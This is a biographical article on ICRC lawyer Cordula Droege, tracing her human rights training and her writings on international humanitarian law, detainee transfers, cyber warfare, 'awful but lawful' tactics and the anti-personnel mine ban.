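# Cordula Droege: her legal career at the Red Cross and her work on the law of war

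## Training and early work in human rights law

Cordula Droege is an international lawyer who has spent most of her career at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that protects and assists victims of war. The ICRC's biographical page, *Cordula Droege*, gives her present post as Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships. She worked on human rights before joining the ICRC in 2005 and, by her own account, arrived with no background in the law of war, which became her subject there.

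### The law of war and the Red Cross

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, limits how armies and armed groups fight. It also protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 are its core. It applies only in armed conflict and to both sides equally, whoever started the war.

International human rights law covers what a state owes the people under its authority, in peace and in war. It overlaps with international humanitarian law (IHL) whenever a state is fighting, and the two can set different rules for the same act. IHL allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep in barracks, while human rights law allows a police officer to shoot to kill only as a last resort against a threat to life. How to fit the two together became one of Droege's main subjects after 2005.

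Three rules of international humanitarian law govern attacks. Suppose an air force wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a block of flats. The rule of distinction allows it to aim at the depot but never at the flats. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the commander expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If the blast is likely to kill forty residents and the depot holds only a few crates of rifle rounds, the attack is unlawful, even though the depot is a military target. The rule of precautions requires the air force to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking that the building is a depot, using a smaller bomb, striking when the flats are empty or warning the residents. Lawyers argue so much about proportionality because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

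The ICRC dates from 1863 and has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions. Its lawyers advise its operations and prepare the legal positions it presents to governments. The "Movement" in Droege's title is the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which consists of the ICRC, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and 192 national societies, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross*.

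### Heidelberg, London and the thesis

Droege told Émilie Max, in *Cordula Droege*, a profile for the women lawyers' network ATLAS, that she first studied literature and switched to law because it offered a surer path to a paying job. Contract, criminal and administrative law left her "bored out of my mind", and she came to human rights only late in her studies. She never had a female professor in her four and a half years as an undergraduate.

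Droege holds a law degree and a doctorate from the University of Heidelberg and an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) from the London School of Economics. Her ICRC biographies give no years for these degrees, but a library record dates the doctorate to 2001/2002. Springer published the thesis in 2003 as *Positive Verpflichtungen der Staaten in der Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention* ("States' positive obligations in the European Convention on Human Rights"), under the German spelling of her name, Dröge. The book is in German, with a summary in English, and has nearly 400 pages before the bibliography.

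The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty that individuals can enforce against European states at a court in Strasbourg. Many of its articles read like prohibitions on the state, for example against torture, arbitrary killing, or interfering with private life without good reason. Lawyers call these negative obligations, because a state meets them by refraining from an act. A positive obligation requires the state to act, for instance by passing a law, sending the police or opening an inquiry.

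The Convention says little about such duties, so the Strasbourg court has had to derive them. Krieger (2014) sets out the court's reasoning in *Positive Verpflichtungen unter der EMRK*. The court starts from the content and importance of the right in question. It adds Article 1, in which states promise to secure the Convention's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. Then it asks what would make the protection effective in practice, since rights must not be illusory.

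Blau (2005), in *Neuere Entwicklungen in der Schutzpflichtdogmatik des EGMR am Beispiel des Falles „Vo/Frankreich“*, an article on the Convention's duties of protection, notes that the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights recognise positive obligations without defining them. In 1988, in a case brought by an Austrian doctors' association, the court expressly declined to develop a general theory of these obligations and preferred to do justice case by case. That approach may suit a judge, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to know in advance what its obligations are. A treatise like Dröge's can fill this gap.

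Blau draws on the book for a division of positive obligations into social, horizontal and procedural ones, and attaches leading cases to them.

A social obligation requires the state to act so that a person can enjoy a right at all. The standard example is the *Belgian Linguistic* case of 1968, in which parents complained that parts of Belgium offered no schooling in French. Blau reads the court as reasoning that a right to education would be largely meaningless if the individual had no claim on the state.

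Horizontal obligations concern harm by private people. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher became fixated on a pupil and eventually shot the boy and his father, killing the father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The court accepted that a state can owe a duty to protect one person from another, but only if the authorities ignored a real and immediate danger, deliberately or through negligence, and the duty does not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The court found that Britain had done enough.

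Blau reports that Dröge's own contribution concerns the old question of whether human rights bind private persons as well as states. Nobody can sue a violent neighbour at the European Court of Human Rights, but if the state must restrain the neighbour, the right still indirectly affects what he may do. Dröge therefore treats this duty of the state, the horizontal duty, as the reverse side of the idea that rights have effects between private persons.

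Procedural obligations include investigation and access to a remedy. Dröge argues that they attach to plain prohibitions as well as to positive obligations, because without them the right would lack its minimum content. A ban on arbitrary killing, for example, means little if nobody has to investigate killings. Krieger explains that this is useful in practice because the court can hold a state responsible for failing to investigate a death in custody, even when the evidence is too thin to prove that officials were to blame for the death.

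Krieger reviews two criticisms that have since been made of the doctrine. Some critics think its results fall short of its promise. The court has refused to read a right to a home or a job into the Convention, repeatedly reasoning that public spending is a political question. Others think the doctrine goes beyond what states agreed to when they signed and intrudes on decisions that belong to parliaments. Both criticisms concern the court's case law rather than Dröge's book, and they apply mainly to social rights. Droege's next substantial work dealt with the procedural question of what a state must do after it has failed someone.

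### Three employers before the ICRC

Her biographies list three workplaces before 2005, without dates or job titles. One is the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. Her thesis appeared as volume 159 of the institute's book series.

Droege's training and early work also included time at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in Costa Rica, which decides whether states have broken the American Convention on Human Rights. It is unclear what she did there. Ehringfeld's *Top trio for human rights* counts the court as one of three regional human rights courts, alongside the European and African courts. Droege told Max that her first non-academic job was at the International Commission of Jurists.

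The Commission is a non-governmental organisation of 60 judges and lawyers, with a secretariat in Geneva, that has promoted human rights through law since 1952. The International Commission of Jurists (2004) counted 82 national sections and affiliated organisations in its yearbook. It also had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets an outside body take part in UN meetings without belonging to the UN. Profiles of Droege shorten the Commission's name to ICJ, so it can be mistaken for the International Court of Justice, the UN's court. None of her biographies mentions a post at that court or elsewhere in the UN.

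She did, however, follow UN negotiations for the Commission. States were then negotiating the Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation, which covered the subjects of her work there, reparations and impunity (the failure to bring those responsible for abuses to justice). Droege has said that she attended the negotiations, though not which rounds. A United Nations (2004) report on one round, held over three days in October 2003, records that many states, non-governmental organisations and international agencies took part. The General Assembly adopted the principles in December 2005.

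She was also present when a UN working group adopted the text of the convention against enforced disappearance, the practice in which officials seize people and then deny holding them. Relatives of the disappeared had worked towards it for 25 years. Droege told Max that half the room had tears in their eyes, including the interpreters, who could no longer interpret.

### The guide on remedy and reparation

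Her main publication from the Commission is a handbook for lawyers, the second in its series of practitioners' guides. The acknowledgments in the revised edition, the International Commission of Jurists' *The Right to a Remedy and Reparation for Gross Human Rights Violations* (2018), state that Droege researched and wrote the first edition, with research help from Isabelle Heyer and a legal review by Federico Andreu Guzmán, a Colombian senior legal adviser at the Commission. They date the first edition to 2005, but the UN refugee agency's library, which also names her as author, lists it as Droege (2006), in *The Right to a Remedy and to Reparation for Gross Human Rights Violations*, and the Commission's own website also uses 2006.

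Sandra Krähenmann revised the International Commission of Jurists' *The right to a remedy and to reparation for gross human rights violations* (2006) in 2013, and Livio Zilli revised it in 2018, so not every sentence of the current edition is Droege's, but the structure is. The chapters of the 2018 edition match those in the summary on the Commission's page for the 2006 edition.

The guide compiles the decisions of international courts and committees in the order a victim's lawyer might need them. If soldiers arrest a man at a checkpoint and nobody sees him again, the lawyer must first establish what duties the state had towards him, and then who can claim. The man can, and his wife may also have a claim, because under the guide, reparation extends in some circumstances to people other than the direct victim. She has a right to an effective remedy, a prompt and independent investigation,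 and the truth about what happened. The state must end the violation if her husband is still in a cell, and take steps to prevent a repetition, such as putting the army under civilian control. The guide then covers reparation in the everyday sense.

Reparation also covers more than money. Restitution returns the victim, as far as possible, to his earlier situation, including his freedom, home and job. Compensation covers losses that can be priced, such as missed earnings, as well as moral damage. Rehabilitation includes medical and psychological care and legal and social services. Satisfaction includes public apologies, memorials and the search for the disappeared. These definitions come from a terminology section added in 2018, according to the International Commission of Jurists' notice of the update, *The right to a remedy and reparation for gross human rights violations* (2018). Droege's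 edition already had the four headings.

The International Commission of Jurists guide treats these duties as complementary, so a state cannot substitute one for another. Citing a UN expert on unlawful killings, it says that a state that pays a family before investigating must still investigate. An earlier basis for this was the Inter-American Court's 1988 judgment in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, which held that states must prevent, investigate and punish violations and, where possible, restore the right and compensate for the damage. Each of those duties requires a state to act, which is also the subject of the thesis.

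The guide states that reparation as such does not include a duty to prosecute, but it gives prosecution a chapter because victims' claims to justice depend on it so closely. Another chapter covers the usual ways in which perpetrators escape punishment: trial before military courts, amnesties, and time limits on prosecution.

The guide's chief limitation, acknowledged in the current text, is that it covers only international law, although some of the most comprehensive and inventive forms of reparation have come from national law. A lawyer can use it to show a domestic court what international bodies require, but will find little in it comparing how well different countries' reparations programmes worked.

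The chapter on the right to truth, at least in the current edition, begins with humanitarian law before it turns to human rights, and the UN principles cover serious violations of both. Droege told Max that many of the abuses she dealt with at the Commission took place in armed conflicts, and that this was how she gradually became aware of the overlap between the two bodies of law. At the negotiations on the principles she met the ICRC's representative, who was about to leave the organisation and encouraged her to apply for the job. The ICRC happened to want someone who knew human rights law for its legal division, and it hired her. She learned humanitarian law, as she put it, "on the go".

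## ICRC legal adviser: writings on detention, human rights in war and cyber operations

Droege held at least three posts at the ICRC before she took over its legal division, and she published her main journal articles during the first two. She signed articles in December 2007 and September 2008 as a legal adviser in the division. By 2012 she headed its Operational Law Unit, probably the post an ICRC biography describes as head of the legal advisers to operations. She then became chief of staff to the ICRC's president, her last post before taking over the legal division. She was chief legal officer by June 2020, when ATLAS profiled her. Her biographies also mention field positions without giving places or dates.

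Operational legal advisers answer questions arising from the conflicts in which the ICRC works, starting with what kind of conflict each one is. The Geneva Conventions apply in full only to wars between states. If a foreign army helps a government fight rebels, both armies are on the same side, so the conflict remains non-international and far fewer treaty rules apply. The advisers must also check that the violence is intense enough, and the rebels organised enough, for an armed conflict to exist.

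Droege wrote about several legal problems that ICRC delegates can face, always noting that the views were her own. For example, if foreign troops capture a rebel and want to hand him to a local security service that tortures prisoners, a delegate who hears of the plan needs to know which rules to cite to the commander.

### Human rights law in wartime

When Droege joined the ICRC, a few governments, including those of Israel and the United States, disputed that human rights treaties bound their forces abroad. In *The Interplay Between International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law* (*Israel Law Review*), Droege (2007) traced how the two bodies of law came to overlap. Delegates drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Geneva Conventions within a year of each other, but the texts had little influence on each other, and probably nobody expected human rights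 to govern wars between states.

UN bodies changed that. After the Six Day War of 1967, the Security Council called for respect for human rights "even during the vicissitudes of war", and in 1970 the General Assembly affirmed that fundamental rights continue to apply fully in armed conflict. The ICRC was slower to accept this. In *Elective affinities?* (2008), which reuses parts of the earlier article, Droege suggests that the ICRC had an institutional motive for keeping its distance from human rights, because people associated them with the "politicised" organs of the UN.

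The hard cases arise when soldiers or agents act outside their own country. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, ruled against Uruguay, whose forces had kidnapped a man in Buenos Aires and held him there in secret. The committee thought it "unconscionable" to let a state do abroad what it could not do at home. Droege concluded from this and similar rulings that human rights law binds a state wherever it controls either territory or a person. That leaves out assassinations abroad, in which the killer never has the victim in custody. Droege found it inconsistent to hold a state to account for abducting someone abroad but not for killing him, though she conceded that not all international bodies had addressed the point.

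British troops killed five people in security operations in Basra during the occupation of 2003. Most of the judges in the English Court of Appeal thought Britain had too little control of the city for the European Convention on Human Rights to apply. One judge disagreed, saying the troops at least controlled their own use of force. Droege rejected his argument because she thought the troops needed control over the victim. She also doubted the majority's view, because the definition of occupation already requires a good deal of authority, so it is hard to see how an occupier could have too little control for human rights law to apply. She preferred to say that human rights law applied in principle and that humanitarian law governed any fighting. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that the killings fell within Britain's jurisdiction.

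### When the two bodies of law conflict

When human rights law and humanitarian law both apply but conflict, lawyers need a way to choose between them. The usual answer is *lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific rule prevails over the general one. The International Court of Justice used it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, reasoning that the human rights ban on arbitrary killing continues in war but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. Critics object that international law has no single legislator to rank its rules, and that the principle provides no way to identify the more specific rule. Lawyers can therefore use it to support opposite conclusions.

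Droege keeps the principle but applies it only when the two bodies of law really contradict each other. Most of the time, she argues, lawyers can read each in the light of the other without setting either aside. When two rules do conflict, she favors the one that is clearer, more precise and better adapted to the circumstances. She makes that choice rule by rule, so humanitarian law does not automatically prevail during a war.

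The law of war and human rights law mostly reinforce each other on detention. Both forbid torture, for example. But the law of war lets an army hold prisoners of war without charge until active hostilities end, while human rights law normally entitles detainees to challenge their detention in court. Under Droege's test, the detailed rules on prisoners of war would prevail. Which law prevails is less obvious for a captured rebel, because the treaties cover detention in civil wars in much less detail.

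The law on killing in civil wars is harder to settle. Rebels in a civil war have no legal status as combatants. If that made them all civilians, the army could shoot them only while they were taking part in the fighting, although its own soldiers would remain targets at all times. Droege reports that the states that drafted the 1977 treaty on civil wars did not intend this, and that the ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows attacks on members of armed groups at any time. Yet many lawyers are reluctant to accept the consequences. Droege asks whether an army may shoot a member of the FARC, then Colombia's largest guerrilla group, while he is out shopping in Bogotá and the police could arrest him.

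Human rights bodies have generally answered no. In one Colombian case, police searched a house in Bogotá for a kidnapped former ambassador, did not find him, waited for the suspected kidnappers to return and shot them without warning. The Human Rights Committee found the force disproportionate. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly when Turkish police fired automatic weapons through a door that a man was unlocking for them. In cases from the war in Chechnya, however, the same court did not question Russia's right to attack the rebels, but asked whether the army had taken enough care to spare civilians, a test close to the one in humanitarian law.

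Droege infers that the European Court of Human Rights implicitly distinguishes between police-style operations and combat. The evidence is weaker than the number of judgments suggests because, as she points out, no government in these cases had argued that it was involved in an armed conflict. The judges therefore never had to choose openly between human rights law and the law of war.

Her own solution depends on how much control security forces have. Where they have enough to make an arrest, human rights law is the more specific law and they must try to arrest. In combat, humanitarian law is more specific and they may attack. Distance from the fighting is the main indicator, along with the amount of armed resistance, the duration of the clashes and the type of weapons. By this test, security forces should try to arrest the shopper in Bogotá but may lawfully attack his comrades in a jungle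 firefight.

Some lawyers complain that such restrictions put the government at a disadvantage, since human rights bodies supervise only states. Droege replies that the two sides never had equal rights to use force. A rebel who attacks soldiers commits a crime under domestic law, even if he follows the law of war.

A control test gives the least guidance in contested areas, where soldiers need it most. Droege admits that nobody can define effective control in an entirely satisfactory way. She cites a US Army report from Iraq in April 2003 that described soldiers who had to switch back and forth between killing and protecting people, and who no longer knew which rules of engagement applied. She advises separating police and military functions as far as possible and training soldiers accordingly.

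She is more confident about the human rights duty to investigate suspicious killings, which she also discussed in her thesis and her guide for the International Commission of Jurists, and she sees nothing in humanitarian law that excludes it. Nobody can investigate every shot in a battle, but without any investigation, soldiers can too easily claim that they expected an attack or that the person killed was caught in crossfire. She would require an investigation at least where there is reasonable doubt that a killing was lawful, especially after a targeted killing.

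### Handing over detainees

The September 2008 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the ICRC's journal, carried both *Elective affinities?* and *Transfers of detainees*. Droege (2008) wrote the latter amid secret transfers in counter-terrorism operations and the presence of multinational forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. The central rule is *non-refoulement*, French for not sending back, which bars a state from transferring someone to another state where they risk torture, other ill-treatment or arbitrary killing. She argues that the rule applies whenever effective control over the person passes from one state to another, whatever the transfer is officially called.

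Refugee law and human rights law broadly prohibit sending people to a country where they would be in danger, but the Geneva Conventions contain only parts of this rule. The Fourth Convention forbids sending protected civilians to a country where they may fear persecution for their politics or religion. The Third Convention lets a state transfer prisoners of war to an ally only once it is satisfied that the ally is willing and able to respect the Convention. Its duty to send prisoners home after the war has no general exception for those who fear returning. The ICRC raised this problem before 1949, but states refused to add an exception. The ICRC has still checked prisoners' wishes case by case in several conflicts, including the wars between Iran and Iraq and between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

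None of these clauses covers civil wars, so Droege turns to Article 3, common to all four Conventions, which does. It bans torture and cruel treatment absolutely. Human rights courts had already reasoned that a ban on torture also forbids handing a person over to torturers, and she sees no reason to read the ban in humanitarian law more narrowly. Although the drafters wrote only limited rules on transfers, Droege argues that nothing in the drafting records suggests they considered every kind of transfer and deliberately rejected wider protection.

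The argument depends on its human rights premise, which the US government did not accept. She notes that the government disagreed when the Human Rights Committee interpreted the UN treaty on civil and political rights as banning such transfers. This mattered in practice because the United States led the coalitions in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Her reading of Article 3 has since gained ground. *Non-refoulement*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, reports that lawyers largely regard the article as containing the rule, and lists her paper as further reading. The rule is still difficult to apply. According to Lawfare's *Better Safe Than Sorry*, before each transfer a force must assess in good faith whether there are substantial grounds to believe that the detainee faces a real risk. *Non-Refoulement in Military Operations*, a study of Danish and other European practice, found the law ambiguous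 on how states should organise these assessments and monitor detainees afterwards.

### "Get off my cloud"

By August 2011 Droege was publicly explaining cyber warfare for the ICRC, in *No legal vacuum in cyber space* (ICRC, 2011). Her long article *Get off my cloud* followed in the Summer 2012 issue of the *International Review*, although the publisher did not put it online until June 2013. In the article, Droege (2012) wrote that she knew of no clear case in which a cyber operation had severely harmed civilians during an armed conflict.

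The closest test case was Stuxnet, a computer virus that reportedly destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. If another state had destroyed them by bombing, an international armed conflict would have begun. Droege thought Stuxnet arguably did not start one, because it was an isolated operation without conventional weapons and did no known damage beyond the centrifuges. She expected state practice to settle such questions.

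She was mainly concerned with what happens once a war is under way. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly restrict "attacks", which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. If shutting down a city's power supply is not an attack, an army may arguably do it to civilians on purpose. Lawyers agree that an act can count as violent because of its consequences. Releasing poison gas is an attack even though nothing explodes, and so is using computer code to open a dam's floodgates. They disagree about whether it is an attack to switch off an electrical grid with code without physically damaging it.

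Michael Schmitt edited the *Tallinn Manual*, a set of rules on cyber warfare that experts drafted at the invitation of a NATO centre. In his earlier writings, he had counted a cyber operation as an attack only if it caused death, injury or physical damage, or at least human suffering or a complete and permanent loss of function. This narrow view stays close to the treaty's word "violence" and excludes trivial disruption from the law of attack.

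Droege thought it left out too much, because bombing one house would be an attack while cutting off electricity to millions of people might not be. She also pointed out that the proportionality rule mentions "damage" as well as death and injury, and that in ordinary English a thing is damaged when it becomes less useful. Requiring permanent loss of function makes little sense for computers, because someone can always restore the data. She concluded that disabling an object can be an attack even if the effect is temporary.

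Droege limits what counts as an attack, because otherwise every blocked website could be one. Armies have long jammed radio broadcasts, and humanitarian law does not treat jamming, propaganda or economic sanctions as attacks. She therefore distinguishes operations that stop something from working in the physical world, such as an electrical grid or an air defence system, from those that merely block communication, such as access to a university website.

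Droege's distinction works best for machines and poorly for banks. She counts disabling a banking system as an attack, but a bank's services consist largely of communication and records, and she concedes elsewhere in the article that lawyers may struggle to agree about interference with banking.

The two positions had already moved closer by the time she published. Schmitt now accepted that an operation could "break" an object without physical damage if the system would not work again until someone repaired it. But in his 2019 article *Wired Warfare 3.0*, he still listed the meaning of "attack" as one of two unresolved debates that will determine how much protection civilians have from cyber operations.

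### Shared networks

Droege regarded shared infrastructure as the most serious problem. Under the prevailing view, once armed forces use a civilian object for military action, even marginally, the whole object becomes a military target unless its parts can be separated. This rule already causes difficulties with power stations. Online it covers almost everything, because soldiers and civilians use the same cables, routers and satellites. She cites an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications travelled over civilian networks. A server on which 5 per cent of the data was military would be a legitimate target for bombs as well as code, and its other users might not know that they shared it with an army.

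The *Tallinn Manual* treats an attack on the whole internet as a purely theoretical possibility. This did little to reassure Droege, because an army could still attack any segment that carried military traffic. The manual also accepts that an entire network may qualify as a target when nobody can tell which route military messages will take.

She concluded that the principle of distinction "appears to hold little promise" for civilian networks, which leaves proportionality as their main protection. A commander who wants to destroy a router must count foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a hospital losing power, as well as the damage to the router. But findings that civilian damage was excessive are rare even in conventional war. Precautions help somewhat. An attacker can map the network beforehand and consult technical experts, and should call off the operation if nobody can judge its effects.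 In some cases the duty to choose the less harmful means may favour a cyber operation over a bomb.

Separating military from civilian networks would solve the problem in theory, but Droege considered it unrealistic because governments would have to build their own cables, routers and satellites around the world. She also doubted that states would soon agree on "digital safe havens", civilian systems that all sides promise to leave alone. She concluded that existing law applies to cyber warfare but may not protect civilians well enough, and that stricter rules might prove necessary. The ICRC's *Cyber Warfare*, a later set of questions and answers, puts more weight on the strengths of existing law, which it describes as designed to cover all kinds of weapons, including future ones.

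### Responsibility for partners

Droege also wrote a two-part blog post with David Tuck, *Fighting together and international humanitarian law*, about states that fight alongside partners. The second part, on ensuring respect for the law and assessing responsibility for violations, is the earliest entry in the ICRC's list of her posts. These are two separate legal issues. In the Geneva Conventions, states promise to respect the rules and to "ensure respect" for them. A state that arms and trains a militia therefore has to consider what it should do to make the militia obey the law. It also has to consider whether it is itself responsible if the militia shoots prisoners.

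Droege had set out the main tests for state responsibility in her cyber article, where the partners were hackers. The International Court of Justice attributes a group's act to a state only if the state directed or effectively controlled the particular operation. The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of an organised group as sufficient. Under the International Court's stricter test, the shooting would not count as the state's own act merely because the militia depended on its money and weapons. The state could still have broken its promise to ensure respect for the law of war, for instance by continuing to supply rifles after learning how the militia treated its prisoners.

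## Chief legal officer, then director

Droege was head of the legal division by June 2020 and possibly more than two years earlier. An undated ICRC biography that gives her the title is stored in a web folder labelled February 2018. This is weak evidence, since the ICRC could have replaced the file later. The post now has a four-year term that can be extended once for another four years. If the same limit applied to her, a start in 2018 would fit her departure in 2026.

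Her predecessor was probably Knut Dörmann. A photograph caption from the ICRC (2008) identifies him as head of the division in August 2008, and the ICRC's *Delegation to EU, NATO and Belgium* later lists him as head of the Brussels office. Someone else could have led the division between 2008 and Droege's appointment.

The ICRC advertised the post again in early 2026. According to the vacancy notice, *Head of the Legal Division*, the holder defines the organisation's legal positions worldwide and ensures that its operations get sound, timely legal advice. The holder also speaks for the ICRC on legal matters to governments, international organisations and academics, and runs the division's units and budget.

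In 2012 Droege could say what she thought counted as a cyber attack and add that the views were her own. When she became head of the division, she became responsible for what the ICRC told governments. Her signed articles from these years mostly explain or defend the organization's positions.

### Explaining the law in new wars

Three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Droege answered readers' questions about the rules that applied in *Armed conflict in Ukraine* (2022). Because two states were fighting, the Geneva Conventions applied in full, along with their first additional protocol of 1977. The UN Charter governs whether a state may go to war, and the protocol expressly rules out interpreting humanitarian law as justifying a breach of the Charter.

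Some Ukrainian civilians were reportedly taking up arms, a few only occasionally. Droege reminded both armies to presume that people are civilians. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. She also warned against circulating pictures of prisoners of war on social media, because the Conventions protect prisoners from public curiosity.

Droege was most critical about heavy weapons in cities. She found it difficult to see how armies could still claim to distinguish soldiers from civilians when they use unguided artillery, mortars and multi-barrel rocket launchers in built-up areas. She listed Mariupol alongside Aleppo, Raqqa, Tripoli and Mosul, so her criticism extended well beyond Russia. However, she did not call every use of such weapons in a city unlawful. The ICRC asks states to avoid using them there unless they do enough to reduce the danger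 to civilians.

She asked the parties to give up weapons unsuited to populated areas, to let civilians leave besieged towns, and to avoid fighting from positions among civilians. The last request applies mainly to whichever side is defending a city. She accused neither side of a particular violation. The ICRC visits prisoners on both sides and passes information about them between the two governments, so it needs both governments to keep dealing with it. She concluded that the war did not call for a "new rule book".

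*Israel and the occupied territories* (Droege and Rushing, 2023), published on 19 December 2023 as part of an ICRC podcast series, is a similar explainer about the war that followed the attacks of 7 October. When fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States escalated in early 2026, Droege (2026) again wrote on Bluesky that the rules bind all parties.

In 2023 she also returned to cyber operations. The ICRC lists a blog post on digital threats to civilians that she wrote with Laurent Gisel, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Joelle Rizk. The post describes four worrying trends and recommends ways to address them.

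### Is the law out of date?

In *Addressing Modern-Day Armed Conflicts*, an article for the *Fletcher Forum* from around the start of the Ukraine war, Droege responded to the complaint that the Geneva Conventions no longer suit modern wars. States wrote most of the Conventions' provisions for wars with each other, but by the time of the article the ICRC counted more than eighty conflicts involving armed groups, in over sixty states.

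Her answer starts with two changes that states made in 1949. Under the older law, a war often counted as a war only if somebody declared it or recognised the enemy as a belligerent. Since 1949, whether a war exists has depended on the facts, which makes it harder for a government to escape its duties by denying the war, although many still try. States also added an article on civil wars to the Conventions, at a time when governments strongly resisted outside rules on their internal affairs.

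Since then, states have banned particular weapons by treaty, and courts have interpreted the old rules for new situations. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice even without a treaty, now sets largely the same limits on fighting in civil wars as in wars between states.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some governments wanted new rules for fighting terrorist groups. Droege replies that calling an enemy terrorist does not affect whether the law of war applies. That still depends on how intense the violence is and how organised the group is, and applying the law does not give the group legitimacy. If the situation does not meet those tests, the state has to use ordinary policing under human rights law. She doubts that a general rewriting of the Conventions would protect people any better. Her main exception is autonomous weapons, for which she wants new rules.

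Droege sees the central problem as the failure of fighters and governments to respect existing law. She blames weak enforcement mechanisms and news coverage, which she says makes violations look normal by reporting them and rarely reporting daily compliance. Her point about coverage is plausible, since a hospital that nobody shells is not news, but it is hard to test because nobody counts such hospitals.

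### "Awful but lawful"

By 2024 Droege was worried about governments that claim to obey the law as well as those that ignore it. In July, in *War and what we make of the law* (Droege, 2024), she wrote that humanitarian law exists to protect lives, not to legitimise devastation. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, quotes a passage in which she says the rules are too often "literally turned on their head", as governments point to the absence of clear violations to justify the destruction that the law was meant to prevent.

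A month later, Droege (2024) made the point more bluntly in *'Awful but lawful' military tactics are undermining the Geneva Conventions*, an opinion piece for the Swiss daily *Le Temps*. It begins with an airstrike that kills dozens of civilians, rockets that destroy a hospital and soldiers who turn back aid convoys. Armed forces often present such events as sad but legal, or "awful but lawful", in the phrase used by lawyers in her field.

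The defence is hard for outsiders to refute. Suppose an army flattens a block of flats and says a command post in the basement made the attack proportionate. Only the army knows what its commander expected when he gave the order. Droege had already noted in her cyber article how rarely anyone finds civilian damage excessive, so nearly every attack would count as lawful if the lack of such a finding were proof of legality.

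The ICRC made the same complaint in its 2024 report on challenges to humanitarian law, which Droege presented in a blog post. The report covers subjects from nuclear weapons to humanitarian aid, but its introduction deals with what the ICRC calls a corrosive tendency in how states interpret the rules. Some states, for example, too readily invoke the narrow exception under which hospitals can lose their protection. Others count military advantage generously but leave out the slower harm to civilians, or treat precautions as a policy choice. The ICRC also rejects the ideas that a state need only obey the rules if its enemy does and that the victim of aggression has more freedom in how it fights.

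Appealing to the law's protective purpose has limits, because protection was never its only purpose. Droege herself describes humanitarian law in the *Fletcher Forum* as a balance between humanity and military necessity, and a general can reply that this balance includes permission to attack. Her argument is strongest against states that interpret an exception too broadly, and weaker when the treaties plainly allow a terrible attack.

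### The case against leaving the mine ban

In March 2025 several governments were openly questioning whether to stay in the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Its members may not use, stockpile or transfer mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near. Lithuania's withdrawal from a separate treaty on cluster munitions took effect that month, and the United States had announced plans to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), Droege and Maya Brehm, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued for staying in the mine ban convention.

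Those who wanted to leave argued that a country under attack may use force to defend itself and survive, and that the drafters of the ban had not foreseen a threat like the one from Russia. Russia never joined the ban, and they also thought it unfair that a country without mines might have to fight one that uses them.

Droege and Brehm reply that the drafters did consider war. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, even in retaliation against an enemy who used them first. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point has to wait until the conflict ends. Droege and Brehm also object to the claim that a country may defend itself by any means, since a basic rule of humanitarian law limits the choice of weapons, even for victims of aggression.

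They also dispute the military value of the mines. In 1996 the ICRC commissioned a study of 26 conflicts since the Second World War. It found no evidence that the mines were indispensable, and officers from 19 countries endorsed the study. An enemy with clearing equipment can breach a minefield fairly quickly unless troops are covering it with fire. The mines also injured soldiers on the side that laid them. A panel of senior officers reaffirmed these findings in 2004. Droege and Brehm add that the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian armed forces had recently made statements consistent with these findings.

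Some governments favour mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Droege and Brehm answer that a child can set off such a mine just as a soldier can while it is live, and that some will fail to switch off. An army that scatters thousands by artillery leaves a dangerous field even if the failure rate is low. The treaty covers these mines too. It allows armies to use anti-vehicle mines, and explosives that a soldier sets off by cable or radio, within the limits of other rules.

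The humanitarian figures support them only in part. The Landmine Monitor recorded 833 deaths and injuries from factory-made anti-personnel mines in 2023, the most since 2011. Civilians made up 84 per cent of casualties that year, but this figure covers all mines and explosive remnants of war, including homemade devices. A defence ministry cannot use it to work out how many civilians would die in a marked and fenced minefield on its own border. Droege and Brehm answer that armies have rarely managed to mark and record their minefields properly in battle.

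The article did not stop the withdrawals. Tollefsen and Evans (2025) report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that by November 2025 five members had given notice, citing national security and military necessity, and at least one more had moved to "suspend" the treaty. Toombs lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among those leaving in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, so two of the governments went ahead despite what their own commanders had said.

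The article's legal argument has little force against a country that leaves the treaty in peacetime, because "never under any circumstances" binds members and the treaty lets them withdraw. Against such a country, Droege and Brehm have to rely on military evidence, which was old and which the ICRC itself had commissioned, and on a prediction about other treaties. They expect that if states drop humanitarian rules whenever they feel threatened, the rules will fail just when people need them. Tollefsen and Evans argue that newer technology has made the mines even less useful, but they also work for the ICRC.

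### The commentaries and the global initiative

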